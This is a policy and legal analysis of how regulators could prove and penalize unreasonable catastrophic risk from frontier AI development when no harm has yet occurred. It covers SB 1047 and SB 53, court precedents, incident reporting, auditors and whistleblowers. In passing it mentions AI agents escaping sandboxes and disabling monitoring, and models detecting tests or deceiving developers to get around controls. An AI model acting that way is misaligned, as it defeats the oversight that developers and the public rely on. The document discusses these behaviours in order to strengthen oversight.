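The formula is also easy to abuse. If an accident could cause $100 trillion of harm, the $50 million containment is worth buying even if the chance of that accident is one in a million. An attorney general can make almost any precaution seem worth its cost by imagining a large enough loss, so a court should want some evidence for *P* before it accepts an enormous *L*.

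### SB 1047's four factors

SB 1047 did not ask courts to do this arithmetic. In section 22606(b), the California Legislature listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

1. The quality of the developer's safety and security protocol.
2. How faithfully the developer implemented and followed it.
3. Whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to what other companies with similarly powerful models had written and carried out.
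4. How well and how rigorously the developer investigated, recorded, assessed and managed the danger of critical harm from its model.

These factors mostly concern how the developer behaved, so a judge could apply them using documents and testimony without settling on a probability. In the 40-day test, the unread alerts would count against the developer under the second factor, and the ignored warnings from its engineers under the fourth.

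The bill would also have required developers to document much of what a court would need. A protocol had to state its requirements clearly enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. Before releasing a model, the developer had to record its safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Each year a senior officer had to sign an assessment of the risk that a critical harm would occur even if the company fully complied with the protocol.

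But the list applied only to the bill's duties of reasonable care. The separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not mention care, so a court might still have had to decide how dangerous the model was. Even a developer with an excellent process could in principle have violated that ban.

The comparison with other developers is the weakest of the four factors. If every frontier developer runs dangerous tests on machines that can reach the internet, a company that does the same has a "comparable" protocol. When one company drops an expensive safeguard, its rivals can drop theirs too and still compare well. The company with the most powerful model may have nobody to compare itself with.

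Judges have dealt with careless industries before. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tug companies did not supply radios. He was more cautious in the *Anna C* case, suggesting that custom might settle whether a barge needed an attendant at night.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 gave courts a wider range of practices to compare a developer's conduct against. According to an analysis by California's Senate Judiciary Committee, these included the practices of comparable developers and those "generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector." The final bill still required developers to consider guidance from reputable standard-setting bodies, but did not include that guidance in the four factors. A court could have considered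 it anyway, because the list of factors was not exhaustive.

### The benzene case

American courts have also considered how much danger a regulator must show before it can act. The best-known decision concerns benzene, a chemical found in motor fuel and solvents that causes leukaemia at high doses.

In 1978 OSHA, the workplace safety agency, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had evidence of deaths at much higher exposures but no evidence of deaths at 10. It relied on a general policy of presuming that no amount of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and setting the limit as low as industry could manage. An industry witness calculated that keeping the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. OSHA replied that it had to choose the most protective limit regardless.

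In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workplace exposure to benzene, but no opinion had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that before setting the limit OSHA had to find that workers faced a *significant* risk that a change in practices could reduce.

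In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, Stevens used two examples to explain what such a finding required. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer is clearly not significant, but if regularly inhaling petrol vapour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. Although the size of a risk is a question of evidence, Stevens regarded its significance as largely a question of policy, so he left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between those odds.

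Stevens added that OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or be scientifically certain. It could use cautious assumptions that might overprotect workers, as long as reputable scientists supported those assumptions. But it had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, and it hadn't tried. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought this requirement would force the agency either to wait for deaths or to "deceive the public" with a meaningless calculation.

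OSHA learned to quantify the risk. It restored the benzene limit of 1 part per million in *Benzene* (1987). When OSHA (2006) tightened the limit for a form of chromium, it estimated that the old limit would cause 100 to 350 extra lung cancers for every 1,000 workers exposed over a working life, far above Stevens's one in a thousand. Companies kept challenging OSHA under the test, but the D.C. Circuit (2017), a federal appeals court, rejected their argument that OSHA lacked evidence of a significant risk from silica dust.

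The delay in regulating benzene may have caused deaths. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, by researchers at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, estimates that 30 to 490 people will eventually die of leukaemia because of exposures above 1 part per million between 1978 and 1987. The upper figure is about 16 times the lower one, even though the researchers had data on 238,000 workers and three studies linking dose to disease.

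An AI regulator would have much less evidence than OSHA, which could use deaths at high doses to estimate the effects of lower ones. No one has observed even a few AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk of others. According to a passage quoted in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53, early measures may turn out to be useless, but waiting for better evidence could "even make mitigation impossible."

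Stevens's odds don't transfer easily to AI either, because he was describing the chance that one person would die. A one-in-a-billion chance that a model kills all eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. At $10 million per life, it would be worth spending up to $80 million to remove that risk. The decision also interprets one federal statute on making safety rules, so it would not bind a California judge hearing a penalty case. A developer would cite it anyway, and the state could cite its passages on uncertainty in reply.

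### Evidence of danger when nothing has happened

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as breaking into a simulated hospital network. A high score is good evidence of how much harm the model could cause, but weaker evidence of how likely that harm is, since someone still has to misuse the model or let it escape. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that ordinary people could reasonably get elsewhere, so the state would also have had to show that the model added to what was already available. A low score proves little if the testers didn't try hard enough, and models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

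A safety case is a developer's written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can help the state by showing what the developer relied on. If the argument depends on someone reading alerts at night and nobody does, the developer's own reasoning shows that the use was unsafe. But the developer chooses the assumptions, and a polished safety case can leave out the danger that matters most. A developer with no safety case may have been careless without having created much danger.

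Near misses are the closest substitute for an accident as proof of unreasonable risk. A 1966 federal law on car safety required manufacturers to warn owners about defects that created an "unreasonable risk of accidents," and General Motors disputed the meaning of those words in two 1977 cases. The first, *United States v. General Motors Corporation* in the D.C. Circuit, concerned a steering part in old Cadillacs. GM had sold six times as many replacements for the 1959 and 1960 models as for those of neighbouring years, some of the parts had broken on the road, and a driver whose part breaks can't steer. The judges held that these facts were enough to show an unreasonable risk, although GM pointed to the absence of reported injuries and its expert predicted only two in the future.

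The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) concerned carburettors that could spill petrol into the engine. Owners had reported at least 665 fires but very few injuries, and GM predicted no more than three more injuries. The court answered that drivers' good luck might not continue, and that the law was meant to prevent serious injuries "before they occur." The trial judge had also ruled that the government did not have to show that a collision or death "has occurred or will occur," according to the Center for Auto Safety's *United States v. General Motors (Defective Quadrajet Carburetors)*.

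Those cases were easier than an AI case would be. The government was only asking GM to notify owners, so the precaution was cheap. The danger of a car losing its steering is also obvious, whereas an agent that escapes from a sandbox would have to take several more steps to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose agents escape in one test in 100, one escape in 100 reaches a critical system, and one in ten of those causes the $100 billion accident. The chance of catastrophe is then one in 100,000 per test, and the expected harm is $1 million. A court that knew how many tests OpenAI had run could use the company's more than 80 losses of control to help estimate the first probability, but it would learn little from them about the other two. The court would also have to count the right number of tests, because a $50 million sandbox looks wasteful for a single test but worthwhile for a developer that plans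 to run 100, with a combined expected harm of about $100 million.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a developer runs *n* independent tests without an escape, the highest escape rate *p* consistent with that record at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives roughly *p* = 3 ÷ *n*. A thousand tests without an escape therefore rule out only rates above about one in 330, and ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million tests.

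Internal warnings show what a developer knew, and they sometimes identify the precaution it skipped. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." He also writes that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. These statements make it hard for OpenAI to call the danger unforeseeable, but they don't identify a flaw in any particular test. An engineer's message pointing out an open port a week before a test would be much stronger evidence. Warnings can also be mistaken, and someone at a company with thousands of employees has probably predicted almost any given harm.

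Departures from a developer's own framework are the easiest evidence to collect, because the court only has to compare a document with what happened. They prove danger only if the skipped step reduced risk. The state's best case would combine several kinds of evidence, for example that the model can attack hospitals, that its sandbox has leaked before, and that the developer ignored an engineer's request for a $10,000 repair.

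### Who has to prove the risk?

The state normally has to prove its case. SB 1047 did not specify a standard of proof, so a court would probably have used the ordinary civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The California Supreme Court accepted in *Weiner v. Fleischman* (1991), as quoted by the legal research service Alexi, that even severe civil sanctions can rest on this standard. It reserved the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence" for matters such as deportation or ending someone's parental rights. A state appeals court later refused to apply the higher standard to a builder who faced only a civil penalty or an order to correct his work, according to FindLaw's *Owen v. Sands, No. A121809* (2009). The California Legislature sometimes specifies the lower standard in a penalty law, as in section 5310 of the Financial Code.

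The state has to prove that, more likely than not, an unreasonable risk existed. That risk may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, so the state doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not.

A court could still miss an unreasonable risk by asking only whether a flaw was more likely than not. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that a sandbox had a flaw that created a 1-in-100 chance of the $100 billion accident. The court would find no flaw and therefore no risk. But a reasonable developer with the same evidence before the test would have estimated a 0.4% chance of an accident, or $400 million of expected harm, and bought the $50 million containment. A statute can avoid this mistake by telling courts to judge the decision on the evidence the developer had, or should have had, at the time.

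A legislature can also move the burden of proof to the company. Stevens noted that Congress had done this for pesticides, and Britain's 1974 Act makes an employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The main argument for this is that the developer has the data. But OSHA's policy on carcinogens shows how it can go too far. Even the policy's opponents conceded that nobody could prove a safe dose of benzene, and no developer could prove that its model is harmless.

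Judge Harold Leventhal, who dissented in part in the steering case, would have presumed an unreasonable risk once the government showed a systematic defect in a vital part. He wrote that such proof, early in the cars' life, would justify a warning "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed." GM would have needed substantial data to rebut the presumption, and a shortage of customer complaints would not have been enough. A similar rule for AI might require the state to show that an important safeguard had repeatedly failed, and then require the developer to explain why the failures were not dangerous.

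Hindsight bias makes people think an event was more predictable than it was. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about three-quarters of the people who judged a flood risk in advance thought it too small to justify a precaution. Most of those who judged the same decision after learning of a flood thought skipping the precaution was negligent. A case without an accident avoids this bias, so it is fairer to the developer in one respect.

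The absence of an accident may introduce the opposite of hindsight bias, because a test that ended without harm looks safe. In about 1970 the car safety agency accepted GM's prediction that carburettor failures would fall sharply and decided not to order a warning. The prediction proved badly wrong. In California's case against OpenAI, the problem is hindsight bias, since the Hugging Face attack makes it easier to believe that an attack was "entirely foreseeable." A judge will decide the unfair competition claim without a jury, under the California Supreme Court's *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. The Superior Court of Alameda County* (2020), but judges can show hindsight bias too.

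### Is "unreasonable risk" too vague?

Developers can object that they can't obey a rule whose meaning a judge will decide afterwards. The US Constitution forbids laws so vague that ordinary people can't tell what they prohibit, though courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones.

The usual reply is that the law already has many such standards. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill's final test was reasonable care, "the default standard in common law." Companies already have to meet that test whenever they might injure someone. The car safety law used the words "unreasonable risk", and the chairman of the Senate committee behind it said he hoped people would apply "some common sense" to them.

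Similar objections have failed in California. The insurer Fremont Life argued that the Unfair Competition Law had not given it enough notice that its conduct could lead to large penalties, but the California Court of Appeal upheld penalties of about $2.5 million in 2002. In the carburettor case, GM challenged the penalties on a different constitutional ground, and the judges rejected its argument with an old quotation about how often "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly."

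SB 1047 had vaguer phrases than "unreasonable risk", such as the "other grave harms" of comparable severity that ended its definition of critical harm. In an online discussion of the guide, one reader worried that judges would interpret those words broadly to suit current politics. Mowshowitz was willing to bet that judges would follow the text.

A constitutional law can still be hard to predict. Courts usually clarify broad words one case at a time, as the D.C. Circuit observed of a "pivotal term" in the car safety law in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988). For AI, that could take decades, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and many cases are likely to settle. Judges also lack the intuition about a model's test scores that experience gives them about the danger of an engine fire.

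GM also had clearer notice than a developer would have under a general duty. Its maximum penalty of $400,000 was for refusing to warn owners after the government ordered it to, so it knew what it had to do before it owed any penalty. The appeals court still told the trial judge to reconsider the amount, because the law was unsettled when GM chose to fight and its decision might have been reasonable.

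A state could treat AI developers the same way by ordering a specific precaution first and penalizing only those that disobey. That would answer most of the vagueness objection, but it would let a developer take each new risk once without penalty. For example, the 40-day test would probably have ended before the state drafted an order.

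## How would a regulator learn that a developer is creating unreasonable risk?

The state can't penalize a dangerous test, or order a developer to fix one, until it learns that the test took place. Victims usually complain after an accident, but the 40-day test had no victims, and only people who worked for the company knew about the unread alerts.

Most examples so far assume that the state detects 25% of violations, but nobody has measured the real figure. If it were 5%, a fine would have to exceed $1 billion, instead of $200 million, to make a developer spend $50 million on containment.

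### What developers publish

A regulator can learn about risk most easily from documents that developers already have to write. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive requires a large developer to publish its framework and risk summaries. Every three months, the developer must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are potentially the most useful for a case like the 40-day test, because the public never sees an unreleased model.

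The developer writes the summaries itself, and the duty covers "any assessment", so a company that assesses less has less to send. In California, a developer can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by notifying Cal OES in writing, whereas in New York the state has to agree. A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

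The state would learn from the framework in the 40-day test that the developer had promised to monitor its tests around the clock, but not that nobody was working the night shift. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

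### The Midas Project's allegations

Outsiders can still catch a company whose documents contradict each other. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project read that framework as requiring safeguards at this level to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and it found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

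OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also had no definitive test for such independence, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project answered that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

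*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a new analysis from September, in which the Midas Project alleged at least three breaches. In May, OpenAI had published a second framework, in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of those ratings. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

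The September allegation is easier to check, because anyone can see that a rating is missing. A court could not settle the February allegation without test results that only OpenAI has. Neither allegation establishes how dangerous the models were. The Midas Project would also have had nothing to allege against a company that had promised less.

### Incident reports

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Under all three laws, if no harm has occurred, an incident counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Because of this narrow definition, OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

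The states differ on how quickly a developer must report and to whom.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
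| Who receives the ordinary report | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| First annual summary due | 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

The event that starts the reporting period matters more than the period's length. A Californian developer that suspects an incident could argue that it hasn't "discovered" one until its investigation ends. Under the New York State Senate's text, and in Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation gives it little extra time.

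Only Illinois sends the report directly to the official who can sue. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to the attorney general, while California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may pass them to other agencies. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page, though most would struggle to tell whether a strange event on their network came from an AI developer.

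The main weakness of the three statutes is their threshold for reporting. Suppose an agent escapes during the 40-day test, enters a hospital's network, and an engineer shuts it down before it does anything. The state would badly want to know about this near miss, but none of the statutes would require a report unless the agent had deceived the developer in the way they describe.

### Auditors paid by the company

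From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with their frameworks and disclosure duties. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and have no financial conflicts of interest.

Under an earlier print of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor would see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then describes any material departures from the rules and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the emergency agency and the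 attorney general. Even if those officials ask for the auditor's report, the developer can show them a redacted version.

Perhaps a year after the test, an auditor who asked for staffing records would discover that nobody had been reading the alerts at night. The auditor would not have to decide whether a sandbox that needed constant monitoring was safe enough.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make payment depend on the result, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that this arrangement makes audits much less reliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) found that auditors whom factories chose and paid routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers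 assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois could copy most of this, although random assignment would be awkward if only two or three firms had the expertise.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

Some developers have voluntarily given outsiders access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto what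 they publish but can require some redactions.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

People with this kind of access can disagree with a company in ways that a reader of its public documents cannot. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

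The public can't check that judgment, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions and to reveal that important evidence was missing. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

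Anthropic invited in a team from METR, which it likens to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, which can act on what they find, and a bank can't ask them to leave. An attorney general could probably subpoena the notes of an assessor like METR, but developers might then stop inviting assessors.

### Whistleblowers

A regulator could learn about the risk from the engineers who warned that the sandbox was leaky. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish a "covered employee" who tells the authorities about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. But it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed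 this group and weakened its safeguards.

An engineer who maintains the developer's servers may not qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. If she reports that the developer broke its published promise to monitor tests, California's general whistleblower law should still protect her, because it covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute. She would have less protection if the developer had made no such promise but was reckless, since SB 53 doesn't make recklessness a violation.

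New York's amended AI act has no section on whistleblowers, but an employee who reports a risk might be safer there. The state's general labour law protects any employee who reasonably believes that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal.

Illinois also gives covered employees a hotline run by the attorney general. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the complaints to directors every quarter. A director accused in a complaint may not see it.

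Protecting employees from retaliation doesn't give them an incentive to risk their careers by reporting a developer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. None of the three AI acts offers a reward. Even if one paid 30%, a $1 million penalty would yield $300,000, less than many senior AI engineers earn in a year.

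### Subpoenas

An attorney general can also demand the records without waiting for a tip. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the US Supreme Court wrote that an agency can investigate because it suspects the law is being violated, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not." California's Supreme Court adopted the same approach in 1961. The attorney general could therefore demand the alerts from every frontier developer's last 50 tests, as long as the request was reasonably specific and relevant to a law he enforces.

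A regulator who can issue subpoenas still has to know what to ask for, and a company can respond slowly or narrowly until a judge intervenes, as California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of doing. Regulators also can't subpoena records that were never made.

### Why look for trouble?

Developers have some reason not to make such records. The state cited OpenAI's October report about agents disabling monitoring in its complaint against the company a few weeks later. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that engineers should run fewer tests, write less down, or define an "escape" so narrowly that hardly anything counts.

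The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that when a company monitors its employees, it prevents some wrongdoing but makes the rest easier for the state to discover. If better logs raise the chance of a $400 million fine from 10% to 25%, they add $60 million to the expected penalty for any lapse they fail to prevent. This added penalty grows with the fine, so a fine meant to improve safety could lead a company to stop looking for problems.

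Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed a partial remedy in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Violators who report themselves would pay a smaller but certain fine, set at or just below what they would pay on average if they kept quiet. In the containment example, the fine is $400 million and the chance of detection is 25%, so a developer that keeps quiet would pay $100 million on average.

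| Developer's choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Buy the containment | $50 million |
| Skip it and keep quiet | $100 million |
| Skip it, report, and pay the full fine | $400 million |
| Skip it, report, and pay a reduced fine | $99 million |

A developer that has skipped the containment won't report itself if reporting brings the full fine, but it will if the fine for those who report is $99 million. Buying the containment is still its best option, so the discount barely weakens deterrence. The state saves the expense of investigating companies that have already reported themselves, and companies that dislike risk no longer face an uncertain penalty.

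The discounted fine must still be higher than the cost of the precaution. If it were $30 million, the developer could skip the $50 million precaution, report itself and still save money. Detection must also be likely enough that the expected fine for staying silent exceeds the fine for self-reporting. If the chance of detection fell to 5%, the expected fine for staying silent would be only $20 million, compared with $99 million for self-reporting.

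SB 53's low maximum penalty leaves little room to reward self-reporting. With a 25% chance of detection, a developer that keeps quiet about one violation expects to pay at most $250,000, so reporting it would save money only if the penalty were lower than that. The bad publicity from a confession could easily cost more. None of the three acts provides a discount for self-reporting, though a judge might treat a confessed violation as less severe.

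The theory also assumes that violators know what they have done, but a developer may not know that its sandbox leaks until it pays someone to check. The law therefore also has to make checking worthwhile, for example by penalizing developers that fail to run basic tests or by reducing the penalty more for those that found the problem through their own audits.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has used the second method since 1995. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly can avoid the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. The agency can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the rules, so it can't profit by skipping a precaution and then confessing. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that companies that reported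 their own violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. But the policy excludes violations that may have created an imminent and substantial danger, and a similar exclusion for AI might leave out the tests the state most needs to hear about.

### What pilots tell NASA

Aviation regulators give up more punishment in exchange for more information. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

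The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such mistakes. Many didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it usually won't fine or suspend a pilot who filed a report within ten days, made the mistake inadvertently and has no recent violations. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since filed more than a million reports.

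SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but the attorney general can still use them against the company that sent them. A neutral body could collect reports of near misses from AI engineers on the terms NASA offers pilots, and warn every lab about a flaw one of them had found. But it would have trouble hiding a report's source, because a description of agents escaping from a particular kind of sandbox might fit only one company, whereas thousands of pilots misread the same charts.

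The exclusion for deliberate conduct would also matter more in AI than in aviation, because a developer saves money by leaving its alerts unread overnight, while a pilot gains nothing by misreading an altitude. It would make sense to waive penalties for an engineer who reports the lapse, but not for the company that chose to leave the alerts unread.

### What California still lacks

SB 53 follows an approach that its supporters call "trust but verify". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out this approach for the governor in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* before the legislature passed the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, suggests that the verification needs work. California will have to strengthen its system of outside evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough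 information about serious incidents. It also has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports deserve attention first. One problem the report singles out is AI that fully automates AI research, which would happen largely inside the companies.

Verification requires people who understand AI systems, and the state competes with developers to hire them. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its contributors worked at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project had joined OpenAI.

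Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself asked the legislature in August to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards."

New York can do more than California without new legislation. Its act lets the Department of Financial Services write any rules it needs to carry out the law, a power Cal OES lacks, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers pay for the new oversight office, so its budget depends less on the legislature. The department could probably specify how much detail a quarterly summary must contain. Requiring reports of near misses would be harder, because the act itself defines an incident.

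## Who can enforce a safety duty when there is no victim?

Only someone the law allows to sue can use evidence of a dangerous test in court. When nobody has been hurt, that is usually the state. Private plaintiffs face a constitutional obstacle in American federal courts, and the three state AI acts give them few ways to sue in state courts.

### The woman who got home safely

A private plaintiff in federal court needs "standing", or a personal stake in the case. She must show that she has suffered or will imminently suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant probably caused it, and that the court could probably remedy it.

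In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this rule to people whom a company had put at risk. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, checked consumers' names against a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a dealership refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, and won an award that stood at about $40 million after an appeal.

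TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of those people to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to any potential creditor in the period at issue. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this second group could not sue for damages, although Congress had let consumers claim up to $1,000 each without proving a loss.

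Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the plaintiffs to a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she arrives safely, that is ordinarily "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit," as TransUnion's lawyer had put it. The hospitals in the 40-day test are in her position, or arguably a weaker one, because they never knew about the danger, and Kavanaugh found it hard to see how an unknown risk could give anyone standing.

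Congress could not solve the problem by giving every American a right to be free from unreasonable AI risk and letting them collect $100 from any developer that violated it. Kavanaugh rejected almost the same scheme, using clean air and water as his example.

A person at risk can still seek an injunction if the danger is "sufficiently imminent and substantial." A hospital that learned of the leaky sandbox on the tenth day might qualify, but it would have to act before the test ended. The Court also left open whether distress about a known danger could support a claim for damages.

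The dissenters thought Congress was better placed than judges to decide what counts as a real risk. The privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron go further in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, calling the decision "a profound usurpation of legislative power." But Kavanaugh also argued for leaving such cases to the government. He thought the executive should choose which violations to pursue and how aggressively, because private plaintiffs don't answer to voters.

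### State and European courts

State courts don't have to follow the federal rule that plaintiffs must show a concrete injury to sue. Writing about *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the law firm BCLP predicted that some lawsuits without an injury might move to more lenient states. In 2019, for example, the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue the Six Flags amusement park for taking her son's thumbprint without the consent that a state privacy law required, even though she alleged no further harm.

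California's Unfair Competition Law is stricter with private plaintiffs, who must have lost money or property, but an organization can sometimes count its own staff costs as that loss. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a medical association could sue an insurer because the association had diverted staff time to respond to the insurer's policy. The four nonprofits that sued five AI developers in November may need a similar argument.

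European courts also require damage before they award compensation, but they define it more broadly. After hackers published the personal data of millions of people held by Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse could itself be damage. Some of the 6,332 people in the TransUnion case might have had a claim under that rule if they had known about the alerts.

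European consumer groups can seek injunctions even if no consumer has been injured. A 2020 directive lets approved organizations sue over violations of certain EU laws, including the AI Act, when those violations "may harm" consumers collectively. However, the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers. A developer would argue that this prevents a national court from hearing a consumer group's case about a dangerous model.

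### Comparing the enforcers

The main candidates for enforcing a safety duty are state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the European Commission's AI Office, and a specialist agency that legislators would have to create.

| Enforcer | Powers | Expertise and resources | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Subpoenas and lawsuits for penalties; injunctions under older laws | Experienced litigators, but few AI specialists; budgets vary widely | Voters elect them in 43 states |
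| FTC | Subpoenas and orders; penalties mainly for breaking an earlier order or rule | Lawyers, economists and some technologists; a little over 1,000 staff in 2025 for most of the economy | The president can fire commissioners |
| EU AI Office | Document demands, model evaluations, restrictions and fines, through the Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025, plus outside scientists | Part of the Commission, which faces pressure from member states and foreign governments |
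| Specialist agency | Could include inspections, licences and blocked releases | Potentially the most expert, if it can compete for staff | Depends on its design; at federal level, the president could probably fire its head |

### Fifteen states and one letter

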